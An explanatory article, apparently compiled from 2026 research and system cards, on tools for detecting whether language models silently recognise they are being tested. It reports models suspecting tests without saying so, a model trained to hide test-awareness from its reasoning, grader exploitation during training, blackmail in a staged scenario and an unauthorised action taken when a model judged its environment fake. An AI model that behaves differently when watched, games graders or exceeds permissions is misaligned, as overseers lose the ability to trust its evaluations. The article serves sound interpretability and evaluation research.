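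The choice of layer can make a probe look much better than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports results for both the best and the average layer of each model. For the chat-trained Gemma 3 12B, the AUC is 0.81 for the best layer but only 0.51 for the average one. With dozens of layers to choose from, one may do well by luck. A useful precaution, described in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), is to compare probes with random directions and with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

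Heidari and colleagues also compared the probe scores with what the models wrote. An AI judge found no sign of test-awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the correlation between the judge's scores and the probe's was always below 0.19. These results would look the same whether the models often had unstated suspicions or the probe was measuring something other than suspicion. The probe direction has some connection to test-awareness, because pushing activations towards its evaluation side made three of the four steered models write about being tested more often.

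Researchers can use sparse autoencoders without choosing a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and people or other models label each feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. If the dictionary has a feature for staged scenarios, a researcher can check whether it is active at each token of the Kyle transcript. But the dictionary may lack that feature, or the feature may be mislabelled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that probes and sparse autoencoders are less likely than an NLA to invent information, because they apply only simple operations to the activation. Both also need less compute, so researchers can run them on far more text.

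### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that it tends to make the model say, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A small change to an activation at layer *l* and token *t* passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at that token and later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records how much each number in the final layer changes for a small change in each number at layer *l*. The lens uses the average of this matrix over many tokens and 1,000 prompts:

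*J*ₗ = E [ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) ], where *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ estimates what that activation would contribute to the final layer in a typical context. The model's usual last step then converts the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency to bring up a concept.

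When Gurnee and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. To measure test-awareness, they took the average log-probability that the lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "guitar".

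The researchers compared this lens score with NLA readings at about 94,000 points in safety-audit transcripts of Opus 4.6. A grader had flagged the NLA readings at 198 of these points as showing test-awareness. In a sample of all the flagged points and 594 others, the lens score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.853. The score also fell on all eleven sets of tests when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

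The two tools agree well despite being quite different, but the lens still isn't practical as an alarm. Flagged points were so rare that a false-alarm rate of only 5% would produce about 4,700 false alarms, against at most 198 correct ones. "Fictional" can also score highly when someone is discussing a novel. The agreement also doesn't prove that the NLA was right, since both tools could be responding to the same staged-looking text.

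The lens produces words rather than sentences, so it can't invent an elaborate story, but it also can't show how the words are related. "Fake" could refer to an email, Kyle or the whole company. Gurnee and colleagues had an AI investigator assess claims about six transcripts using either the lens or an NLA. It did about equally well with either tool on four of them, including the blackmail test. In another transcript, Opus 4.6 gave an even number because even numbers earned a reward, and the lens showed words such as "reward" and "contestant". The investigator called this evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive" and scored 4.5 out of 10 with the lens, compared with 10 with the NLA. However, the answer key came from the original NLA study, and this gave the NLA an advantage.

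The lens also reads only one token at a time, so it may show "black" when the concept is "black hole". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes this problem and presents an extension in which the model proposes whole phrases and each phrase is scored against the activation. In tests on five models, the right phrase ranked in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts. The proposals draw on the original prompt, though, so a phrase such as "safety evaluation" could enter the list because the text suggests it. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which addresses a different weakness. It groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give noisy results. In tests, it showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

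### Asking the model afterwards

The simplest method is to show the model the finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model may put together clues it had not connected during the run, so a "yes" may be a new conclusion. They add that the model may answer dishonestly, and that a deceptive model would have the most reason to do so. They speculate that an NLA is less exposed to the first problem because its verbaliser never sees the whole transcript. They also think it is less exposed to the second because its reward doesn't depend on whether the target model would have answered honestly.

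Asking a model after a run whether it was being tested may not show what it suspected during the run. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate of mentioning being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have silently recognised more tests during the run, or it may just have been better at spotting them once asked.

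Follow-up questions have the advantage of needing no access to the model's activations, so outside evaluators can use them on any model. A "no" can also be informative, because an honest model that sees no test even when asked directly, with the whole transcript available, probably didn't suspect one earlier. To reduce the effect of wording, *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 20 questions and counts how many of the answers point to a test. Three of the questions avoid mentioning evaluation, including one that asks whether the interaction seems to have "emerged naturally".

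### A test with a known label

Most of these comparisons lack a label for whether the model suspected a test on a particular prompt. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create one by training Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then taught the model to keep the symbol in its answers but leave the symbol and any mention of tests out of its written reasoning.

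How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers by default and 94.3% when the prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. When the prompt described the interaction as not being an evaluation, the rate was below 1% on every dataset tested. Without either description, the symbol appeared mostly when prompts had exam-like features, and it was in 99.7% of answers to the multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark.

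Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether other tools could predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They built the tools on the original Qwen model, which had no information about what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best of ten probes, 0.72 for the best of 22 ways to score the Jacobian lens, and 0.63 for the best use of an activation oracle. These figures are probably too high, since each comes from the best of several options. On one set, the prompt's first word alone predicted the symbol almost perfectly.

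Probes built from contrasting prompts did particularly badly. One that used real-user and evaluator prompts, like those of Heidari and colleagues, had a median AUC of 0.49, which is about chance. The best probe was trained on reasoning in which the original model sometimes wrote that it might be facing a test. A probe can evidently separate benchmark prompts from real ones without detecting whether a model has recognised a test.

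These results don't show how well the tools would work on the Kyle transcript. In tests of agents, including simulated-company scenarios like Kyle's, the symbol almost never appeared, even when the model was told it was being evaluated. The model also learned to produce the symbol, and the symbol may not exactly match the model's recognition of a test. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs, so the experiment can't show whether NLAs would have done better.

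The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A description, with no specific question asked | It may add false but plausible claims or omit a suspicion |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | An answer in words | It may answer from the question, nearby text or its own knowledge |
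| Linear probe | One activation | A score for one property | It may respond to the wording or format of tests, and results vary by layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | A few active features with labels | The dictionary may lack the relevant feature, or the label may be wrong |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | A ranked list of single tokens | The words may have several meanings, and their relations are missing |
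| Follow-up question | The transcript and a question | The model's own answer | The model may draw a new conclusion or answer dishonestly |

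## What did the readings show in tests of Claude Opus 4.6?

The phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario" came from one run of one test. Anyone who goes through enough readings will eventually find a striking one, so a single example matters less than how often such readings occur and whether they are more common in tests than in real use. To investigate this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the same procedure on transcripts from 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and on transcripts of real use.

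### How the researchers counted

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, drawing from any turn but excluding tool calls. The NLA wrote a reading for each token, and an AI grader decided whether the reading showed test-awareness. A transcript counted as aware if any of its 50 readings did. A separate grader checked whether the model had stated a suspicion itself. Each reading is about 500 tokens long, so even this small sample produces about 25,000 tokens per transcript.

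The researchers found the first grader hard to design because it had to accept readings that refer to a benchmark or a test setting and reject those that only describe a task's subject or format. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it accepted a reading that mentioned "a complex GPQA-style question" and rejected one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam, which is meant for people. On a multilingual benchmark, it accepted "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" and rejected a reading about an answer to a Nigerian exam, also meant for people.

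This makes "aware" a broad category. It includes "this is a safety evaluation context", from the blackmail test, which is close to what most people would call a suspicion. It also includes "Consistent with swebench task format", which only identifies the kind of problem.

Two of the researchers graded 186 readings by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. That is good agreement for single readings, but the counting rule gives each transcript 50 chances of a mistake. If the grader wrongly accepted 3% of readings, about 78% of transcripts with no test-awareness would count as aware. The low rates in real use show that false positives were nowhere near this common in ordinary conversations, but they are weaker evidence about text that looks like an exam, which is harder to grade.

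### Tests compared with real use

Seven of the 16 evaluations were alignment evaluations, which look for harmful or dishonest behaviour, and nine measured capabilities. For comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three kinds of real transcripts:

- sessions in which Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code, the company's coding agent
- a random selection of traffic from the Claude.ai chat service and Anthropic's programming interface, from users who had agreed to let the company train on their data
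- traffic from those same services that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as an attempt to get around the model's safeguards

The flagged traffic is the hardest comparison, because a real request for something dangerous can look much like an alignment test.

The readings showed test-awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never said it suspected a test. It said so in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, the blackmail test.

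Anthropic gives individual rates for two evaluations. In a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the readings showed test awareness 16% of the time, and the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary Claude.ai use.

The higher of the two rates, 26%, comes from SWE-bench Verified, a routine coding benchmark, rather than from a staged moral dilemma. The rate can be higher there because the grader counts any reading that shows recognition of a benchmark, and some readings on SWE-bench Verified included its name. A model that recognises a coding benchmark hasn't necessarily noticed that anyone is checking its ethics. The 26% is therefore evidence that Opus 4.6 can recognise an evaluation without mentioning it, but it has little bearing on whether the model's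 good behaviour in safety tests is genuine.

The Claude Code sessions are the closest match for the coding evaluations. The readings flagged 2 of 50 sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the readings probably reflected the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 4% as an approximate noise floor and therefore used 5% as their threshold.

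Two flags in 50 everyday coding sessions give a very uncertain baseline, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 13.7%. Leaving out the two flagged sessions, which were about evaluations, doesn't help much, because no flags in 48 sessions is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is well above the first interval, but the 16% on destructive coding is only slightly above it. An evaluation with a rate of 6% or 8% counts towards the "10 of 16", but it could easily be no different from everyday coding work. The Claude.ai rate is a lower baseline, but casual chat is a poor comparison for a coding test.

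### What the 50-token rule does to the percentages

A rate of 26% does not mean that 26% of readings mentioned a test. Suppose that each reading has the same probability *p* of showing test-awareness, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of 50 does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

Solving for *p* gives the share of tokens that would produce each published rate:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/50)

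For *P* = 0.26, *p* is about 0.006, or roughly one token in 166. The same formula gives the rate the researchers would have found by sampling 300 tokens per transcript.

| Transcripts | Counted as aware, 50 tokens | Share of tokens, if independent | Counted as aware, 300 tokens, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude.ai use | under 1% | under 0.02% | under 6% |
| Claude Code sessions | 4% | 0.08% | 22% |
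| Destructive coding | 16% | 0.35% | 65% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 0.60% | 84% |

The last column shows how much the main results depend on a rule that the researchers chose for convenience and call arbitrary. If they had used six times as many tokens, with the same model and tool, they might have reported that Opus 4.6 recognised SWE-bench Verified most of the time.

Real tokens are not independent. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, and a model that has recognised a test will probably go on representing that for a while. Different patterns could therefore produce the same 26%. Every transcript might contain about one aware token in 166, or 26% of transcripts might contain many and the rest none. If a tenth of the tokens in a transcript were aware, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them 99.5% of the time, so the rule would catch nearly all such transcripts.

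An isolated mention could be a slip by the verbaliser, whereas repeated mentions would suggest that the model kept representing the idea. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret individual transcripts, they give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens, but a single mention is enough under their counting rule.

### Steering the model and rewriting the prompts

The researchers had no known correct answer to check the count against, so they changed things that should make the model more or less confident that it is being tested, and looked at whether the count rose or fell as expected. Comparing evaluations with real use was one such check, and they added two more.

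One of these was steering. They made a steering vector by taking the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and subtracting its activations on a matched prompt without that statement. They then added or subtracted this vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer. This strength generally left the model's writing coherent.

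On all six evaluations, adding the vector raised the rate of test-awareness in the readings and subtracting it lowered it. This included MMLU and GPQA Diamond, where the model never stated a suspicion. The evidence is weaker than it appears because the steering also alters the layer that the NLA reads. The result could partly show that the NLA can describe a vector the researchers have just added.

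They also went back to transcripts from the safety audit of Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic had subtracted the vector at several strengths up to 0.1 on nine alignment evaluations. On three of these, test-awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger, both in the readings and in the model's own statements. On the other six, both were close to zero even without steering, so by this measure Opus 4.6 showed hardly any sign of recognising most of the alignment tests in its audit.

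For the remaining check, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use. One GPQA question gives data from a nuclear magnetic resonance experiment on "an unknown organic compound" and asks the model to choose between four lettered options. In the rewritten version, a chemist says hello, explains that they have just made a compound in the lab, lists the same data in a friendlier format and asks which of the same four it is.

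The researchers checked a sample of the rewritten prompts to make sure the tasks hadn't changed. A separate AI grader often, though not always, judged the new versions more realistic. The researchers left the system prompts alone because these describe the tools that agents need, so any clues in them remained.

On all eleven evaluations, test-awareness in the readings was the same as before or lower. But several of the differences were small enough to be noise, and test-awareness could hardly fall on evaluations where it started near zero. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar check of the Jacobian lens and got a somewhat clearer result.

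The rewritten prompts give a fairer comparison than evaluations against real use, but a less clear-cut result. A SWE-bench problem differs from a Claude.ai chat in subject, length and the kind of answer it needs, and any of these could affect the readings. Rewriting a prompt keeps the task the same and mainly changes how it looks.

### Why the readings missed suspicions that the model stated

The blackmail test went the other way from the rest. There, the readings showed test-awareness less often than Opus 4.6 stated it.

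Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling. In the blackmail test, the model's responses are thousands of tokens long, and a stated suspicion takes up only a small part. If a response has 3,000 tokens and the model states its suspicion in a 30-token sentence, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss that sentence completely about 60% of the time.

Sampling can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also looked at NLA readings from tokens right next to where the model wrote that it might be in a test, and those readings didn't mention a test either.

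They leave this for future work, but there are at least two plausible reasons. First, a language model can draw on earlier tokens, so once the suspicion is in the text, the model can return to it when it becomes relevant without keeping it in every activation. The activation a few words later may mostly represent how the next sentence should go. Second, the verbaliser may have left out a suspicion that was present in the activation.

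In either case, a reading with no mention of a test is weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one. The NLA missed suspicions in the one setting where the researchers could be sure the model had just expressed them. It presumably also misses some unstated suspicions, which would make the rates on the other evaluations too low. Mistaken readings like those of the two Claude Code conversations about designing evaluations would make the rates too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

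Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions, and warn against treating them as probabilities. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

Figures for different evaluations are hard to compare, because the verbaliser can name a famous benchmark in a word or two but needs longer to describe an invented scenario. The figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified and 16% for the destructive-coding test therefore don't establish that Opus 4.6 was more suspicious of SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the same evaluation before and after a change, as the researchers did with steering and rewritten prompts, avoids this problem.

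### What Anthropic measured in later models

Anthropic publishes each major model with a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Several of the 2026 cards include measurements of unverbalised awareness, but the methods changed from card to card, so the numbers don't form a trend.

The most detailed breakdown concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April in *System Card* (2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, an analysis of the model's internals suggested that it privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The summary also breaks the results down by turn:

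| What the analysis found | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| No awareness | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| Awareness in the activations only | 6.5% |
| Awareness in the model's output only | 0.8% |
| Awareness in both | 0.3% |

Analysis of the model's activations found clear awareness of being tested in 6.8% of turns, and in nearly all of these the output didn't mention it. The model stated a suspicion in 1.1% of turns, but the analysis found clear awareness in only about a quarter of those. The analysis therefore seems to miss most of the suspicions that the model states, so the anomaly from the blackmail test was probably not limited to that evaluation.

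Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, used an NLA to study a related question, whether the model recognises during training that its work will be graded. Researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and read 50 random tokens from each, as in the Opus 4.6 study. In about 5% of episodes, the readings showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned. A classifier flagged the model as adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading.

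The 5% isn't comparable with the rates for Opus 4.6, because recognising a grader is different from suspecting that a situation is fake. A model in training really is being graded, so this awareness is correct. The figure is also an average over training, and the finished model may differ. Anthropic didn't trust the method to give precise rates and thought 5% might be too low, because 50 tokens are a small part of an episode.

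In the same card, researchers used linear probes to measure test-awareness itself, comparing real Claude Code sessions with simulated ones modelled on real sessions. About 30% of the simulated sessions scored no higher on the probes than the median real session. The figure would be 50% if the probes couldn't distinguish the two, so by this measure the simulations were fairly convincing but not perfect.

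In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, dropped the 50-token rule. Researchers sampled 300 tokens from each transcript, this time including tool calls, and reported the percentage of those tokens whose readings showed test-awareness. This measure is better because sampling more tokens doesn't by itself raise it, and because it distinguishes a transcript with one such token from a transcript with a hundred.

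They also compared the readings with a set of probes and with a follow-up question that asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation. All three methods showed high levels of test-awareness in Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, in which an AI investigator puts the model through many scenarios. All three also gave higher scores to scenarios that another Claude model had rated as more suspicious. A scenario in which the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself about undermining the sandbox's security scored 9 or 10 out of 10 for suspiciousness, while a question about money and happiness scored 1.

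Yet the three methods agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed awareness. They disagreed most on the most realistic scenarios, which researchers had built from real Claude Code sessions. The probes gave similar results for these scenarios and for actual sessions, but the NLA readings and the follow-up question both showed markedly more awareness in the scenarios than in real use. A researcher's conclusion about whether these tests were realistic enough would therefore depend on the method.

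Anthropic suggests that the methods may capture different aspects of test-awareness, or some or all may be noisy or flawed. The Opus 4.6 study did not compare methods on its transcripts in this way, so its rates could be subject to similar disagreements. Anthropic found no evidence of a dramatic jump in test-awareness from earlier models to Mythos 5, but described the level as significant.

The card also reports that readings showed increasing grader awareness over training in coding exercises where Anthropic saw a high risk that the model would exploit an AI grader. An automated monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but it flagged far fewer episodes. These results come from a version of the model that differed in important ways from the final Mythos 5.

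The gap between how often the readings show suspicion and how often a model states it can also shrink because the model states it more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says significantly more often than earlier models that it may be in a test. A lower rate of unstated suspicion in such a model wouldn't necessarily mean that it suspected tests less often.

By September, Anthropic was using the readings to find unusual cases, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. An AI investigator with access to an NLA examined transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early version of the model. It looked for places where the readings differed from what the model had written or done. In some transcripts, the readings suggested that the model thought it was in a test, but it didn't mention this and behaved well.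 In others, they suggested that it thought the environment was fake, and it took an unauthorised action anyway. The card gives no rate for either pattern, and a rate from these flagged transcripts would not apply to the model's behaviour in general.

In one example, a simulated conversation lasts many months and the user has become heavily dependent on the model. The model handles this well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly encouraging them to turn to a therapist and to people in their life. The readings at several tokens refer to an evaluation, although nobody in the conversation mentions one. One reading describes "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The model briefly considers in its written reasoning whether the conversation might be a roleplay or a test of its consistency, but only much later.

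## Do the readings show a belief about being tested?

A reading can pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what that activation does. In their October 2026 paper, Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes the role a state plays in producing the output, and they argue that reconstruction never tests for faithfulness. If they are right, the readings from Opus 4.6 could show that the model distinguishes tests from real use without showing that it believes anything about tests.

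### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In their invented reading about bad news, the clause about words like "sorry" identifies the activation, and the clause about the model softening the news explains it. They also consider replacing the second clause with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

Each explanation's score depends only on how close it brings the reconstruction to the original activation, not on whether it is true. Suppose the error is 0.30 with the "sorry" clause alone, 0.28 with the softening clause added, and 0.27 with the social-class clause added instead. Training would then favour the social-class explanation, even though it is false. Suppressing the state in the model could distinguish the two explanations. If the state softens bad news, the model should become blunter, but there is no reason to expect that if the state estimates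 social class.

One result seems to count against this argument. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from readings, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score measures closeness to the right region, where true claims usually happen to lie. The deleted claims were also all about the input text, and nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model was thinking.

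It can also be proved that no reconstruction score, however high, guarantees what a human reader will learn from the readings. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, considers a consistent relabelling of the readings. If the verbaliser swapped the words "test" and "holiday" wherever they occurred, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but a person would read that the model suspects a holiday instead of a test. The warm start and the KL penalty make such a swap unlikely in a real NLA, but the score doesn't measure how well those safeguards worked.

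The reward also can't distinguish between some readings with different meanings, as Chen (2026) points out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The reconstructor makes a single guess, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the activations that fit the reading. Two readings with the same average and the same expected squared error can therefore receive the same reward. For an activation with only one number, the readings "It is −1 or 1, equally often" and "it is usually 0, but one time in four it is −2 or 2, equally often" both have an average of 0 and an expected squared error of 1.

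Denamganaï also measured how much a reader learns in practice, using the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each of about 95 conversations per model, an AI wrote a short true account and several fluent versions with one or two details changed. Denamganaï then scored various judges on a scale where 0% was their result with shuffled evidence and 100% was a perfect ranking. With Qwen, judges that used the readings or the activations scored 58% to 74% at finding which conversation an account described. An AI judge with only the readings scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma at telling the true account from the altered ones, compared with 92% to 100% when it had the transcript.

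These models are small, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 is probably better. But those details were plain facts about a conversation, which should be easier to get right than a claim about what a model believes.

### Format or belief?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Opus 4.6 tracks the difference between tests and real use, since the awareness count moved as expected in all three checks (the comparison with real use, the steering and the realistic rewriting). But they object that the count would have moved in the same way if the state encoded how artificial a prompt is or how a benchmark is formatted.

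Philosophers know this as the disjunction problem. If a state becomes active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso, it might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. More prompts about the same three cities won't show which. The same ambiguity arises in the Opus 4.6 study, where the tests were mostly the prompts that looked like tests. A state active on those prompts might stand for being tested or for a prompt that looks like a test.

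The format explanation easily accounts for the readings on capability benchmarks. One of them, "Consistent with swebench task format", is practically a statement of it. The explanation also fits the results of realistic rewriting. The chemist's version of the GPQA question removed the exam phrasing and lettered options as well as the appearance of a test, so either change could explain a fall in the count.

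The steering results are a little harder to explain this way. The researchers made their vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, which has nothing to do with lettered options. Yet subtracting the vector lowered the count on MMLU and GPQA Diamond. This suggests that the state has something to do with the idea of a test, not only with layout. But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one. In the two flagged Claude Code sessions, for example, evaluations were just the topic.

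Benchmark formatting can't explain the readings from the blackmail test, because its prompt consists of company emails and looks nothing like a benchmark. The prompt's artificiality could account for the words "constructed scenario", but "designed to manipulate me" adds a purpose and a target. For the format explanation to hold, the verbaliser must have supplied those itself. That is possible, since the verbaliser is a language model that can guess what a staged story about an AI's shutdown is for, but the explanation then depends on the verbaliser's guess as well as a state in the model.

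Real traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful provides weak evidence against the simplest version of the artificiality explanation, which is that any contrived prompt is enough to produce readings about tests. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use invented scenarios, such as a role-play in which the rules don't apply, so if that explanation were right, this traffic should have produced many such readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the rate on their real-use transcripts, which include this traffic, as low but not zero. The evidence is weak because flagged traffic also includes blunt requests for something dangerous, which don't look staged, and because the grader accepted only readings that referred to a test, so "contrived jailbreak attempt" would not have counted.

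The format explanation is therefore strong for SWE-bench and GPQA and weaker for Kyle. The Kyle case is the one that matters for safety, but the evidence for it comes more from the wording of a few readings than from the counts.

### Do probes follow format or purpose?

Researchers have studied the same question more directly with linear probes. They usually train a probe by contrasting benchmark questions with real users' chat messages, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately by adding real requests that an AI had rewritten as benchmark questions, and conversational prompts from a test dataset. Devbunova trained one probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the usual two kinds of prompt and another on all four. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations.

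| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational prompts from a test dataset | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in conversational form | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe responded to a prompt's format, specifically rigid templates, rather than its tone. Rewriting real requests in formal academic language had almost no effect on it. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench as an evaluation, though both are sets of harmful requests for safety testing.

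The other probe's score of 100% more likely means that it learned to recognise the dataset behind the conversational test prompts than that it detects purpose. Each of these prompts is only the opening line of a dialogue from a reasoning dataset, which Devbunova calls a proxy, and gives a model hardly any reason to suspect a test. The probe was also trained on other prompts from all four sources.

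The same weakness affects a larger study. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* used Devbunova's prompts to test whether open-weight models could tell tests from real use when format didn't distinguish them. The best AUC was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts. Many models had evidently relied on format. But the scores may be low partly because the opening lines contain little for a model to recognise.

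That study also reports a result that seems to favour a deeper representation, though differences in wording may explain it. Paraphrasing the prompts of another dataset cut Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at identifying tests from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe on the models' activations kept an AUC of at least 0.98. The paper concludes that the internal distinction survives even when the model's answers are wrong. However, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that a classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.993 on the dataset's original 400 prompts. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests, so words like "choices" and "would" distinguish them. Paraphrasing probably leaves much of that difference in place.

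Noël's main finding is that a probe's direction depends much more on how the prompts describe evaluation and real use than on the tasks used to build it. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as real use, then built a probe from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the task text unchanged. Two probes built from the same combination but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for probes built from different combinations. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the description of real use could change the correlation between model size and score from 0.94 to −0.82.

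Noël stresses that this is a criticism of the measurement and doesn't show that models lack a representation of being tested. The criticism applies to the steering check on Opus 4.6, because the vector came from a statement about testing and a matched control, and other wording might have produced a rather different vector. It doesn't apply directly to NLA readings, since an NLA needs no contrasting prompts.

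### What would count as a belief

In a functional sense, a state is a belief if it responds to evidence, persists, combines with other information and guides action. We can apply this definition without settling whether a model is conscious.

A belief about Kyle should respond to evidence of any kind. An unlikely coincidence in the plot should strengthen the suspicion of being tested, and so should a file path that contains the name of a scoring program. Good evidence that the company exists should weaken it. Rewriting prompts in a friendlier style tests the response to only one kind of evidence. The questions researchers ask models afterwards can have the same limitation. For example, *EvalDetectBench* includes a question about whether an interaction emerged naturally "rather than being pre-planned", but a scripted sales call is also pre-planned and isn't a test of the model.

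*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a strict standard for persistence, crediting a model with a belief about a multiple-choice question only if it gives the same answer in ten out of ten neutral runs, before any hint pushes it towards another. One could rerun the blackmail scenario ten times and check whether the readings mention a test at the same point. So far, the evidence for persistence within a run is weak. A single aware reading out of 50 was enough to count a transcript, and readings right next to Opus 4.6's own written suspicion did not mention it. That doesn't rule out a belief, because people also hold beliefs they aren't thinking about, but the suspicion should come back when it becomes relevant.

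Combination is probably the most demanding requirement. If Opus 4.6 believes that the company is invented, it should also expect that Kyle's wife is invented and that no shutdown will follow. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) proposes a general form of this standard, in which the model's later computation should use an edited state's new value as its supposed meaning requires. A vector that only makes a model write the word "test" more often would not meet this standard.

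Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide limited evidence that a reading can show a belief. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in a reading, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often, as it should if it now expected a penalty for even ones. They see this as evidence that the model held a belief before it chose. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the edited vector may have worked like an extra line in the prompt, in which case the edited state could be a representation of the instructions or just a disposition towards certain answers. The experiment measured only one consequence, so we can't tell from it which interpretation is right. No one has yet edited a reading about test-awareness in this way.

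Finding an unstated suspicion in a model's internals doesn't show that it changes the model's behaviour, because information can be present and have no effect. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a probe that predicted a behavioural trait well (R² = 0.795) from a direction that had no causal influence on the behaviour.

The opposite mistake is to change a model's behaviour and misidentify the cause. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences where a model wrote about being tested and the rest of its reasoning. Fixing 5,000 of them at their usual values almost eliminated such sentences. In QwQ-32B, this kind of intervention also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. That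 doesn't prove the model had been refusing because it suspected a test, since the same neurons also promote refusal directly. When the researchers left that part of the neurons' output unchanged, about half of the lost refusals came back, while the model still hardly ever mentioned tests.

### A crossed experiment

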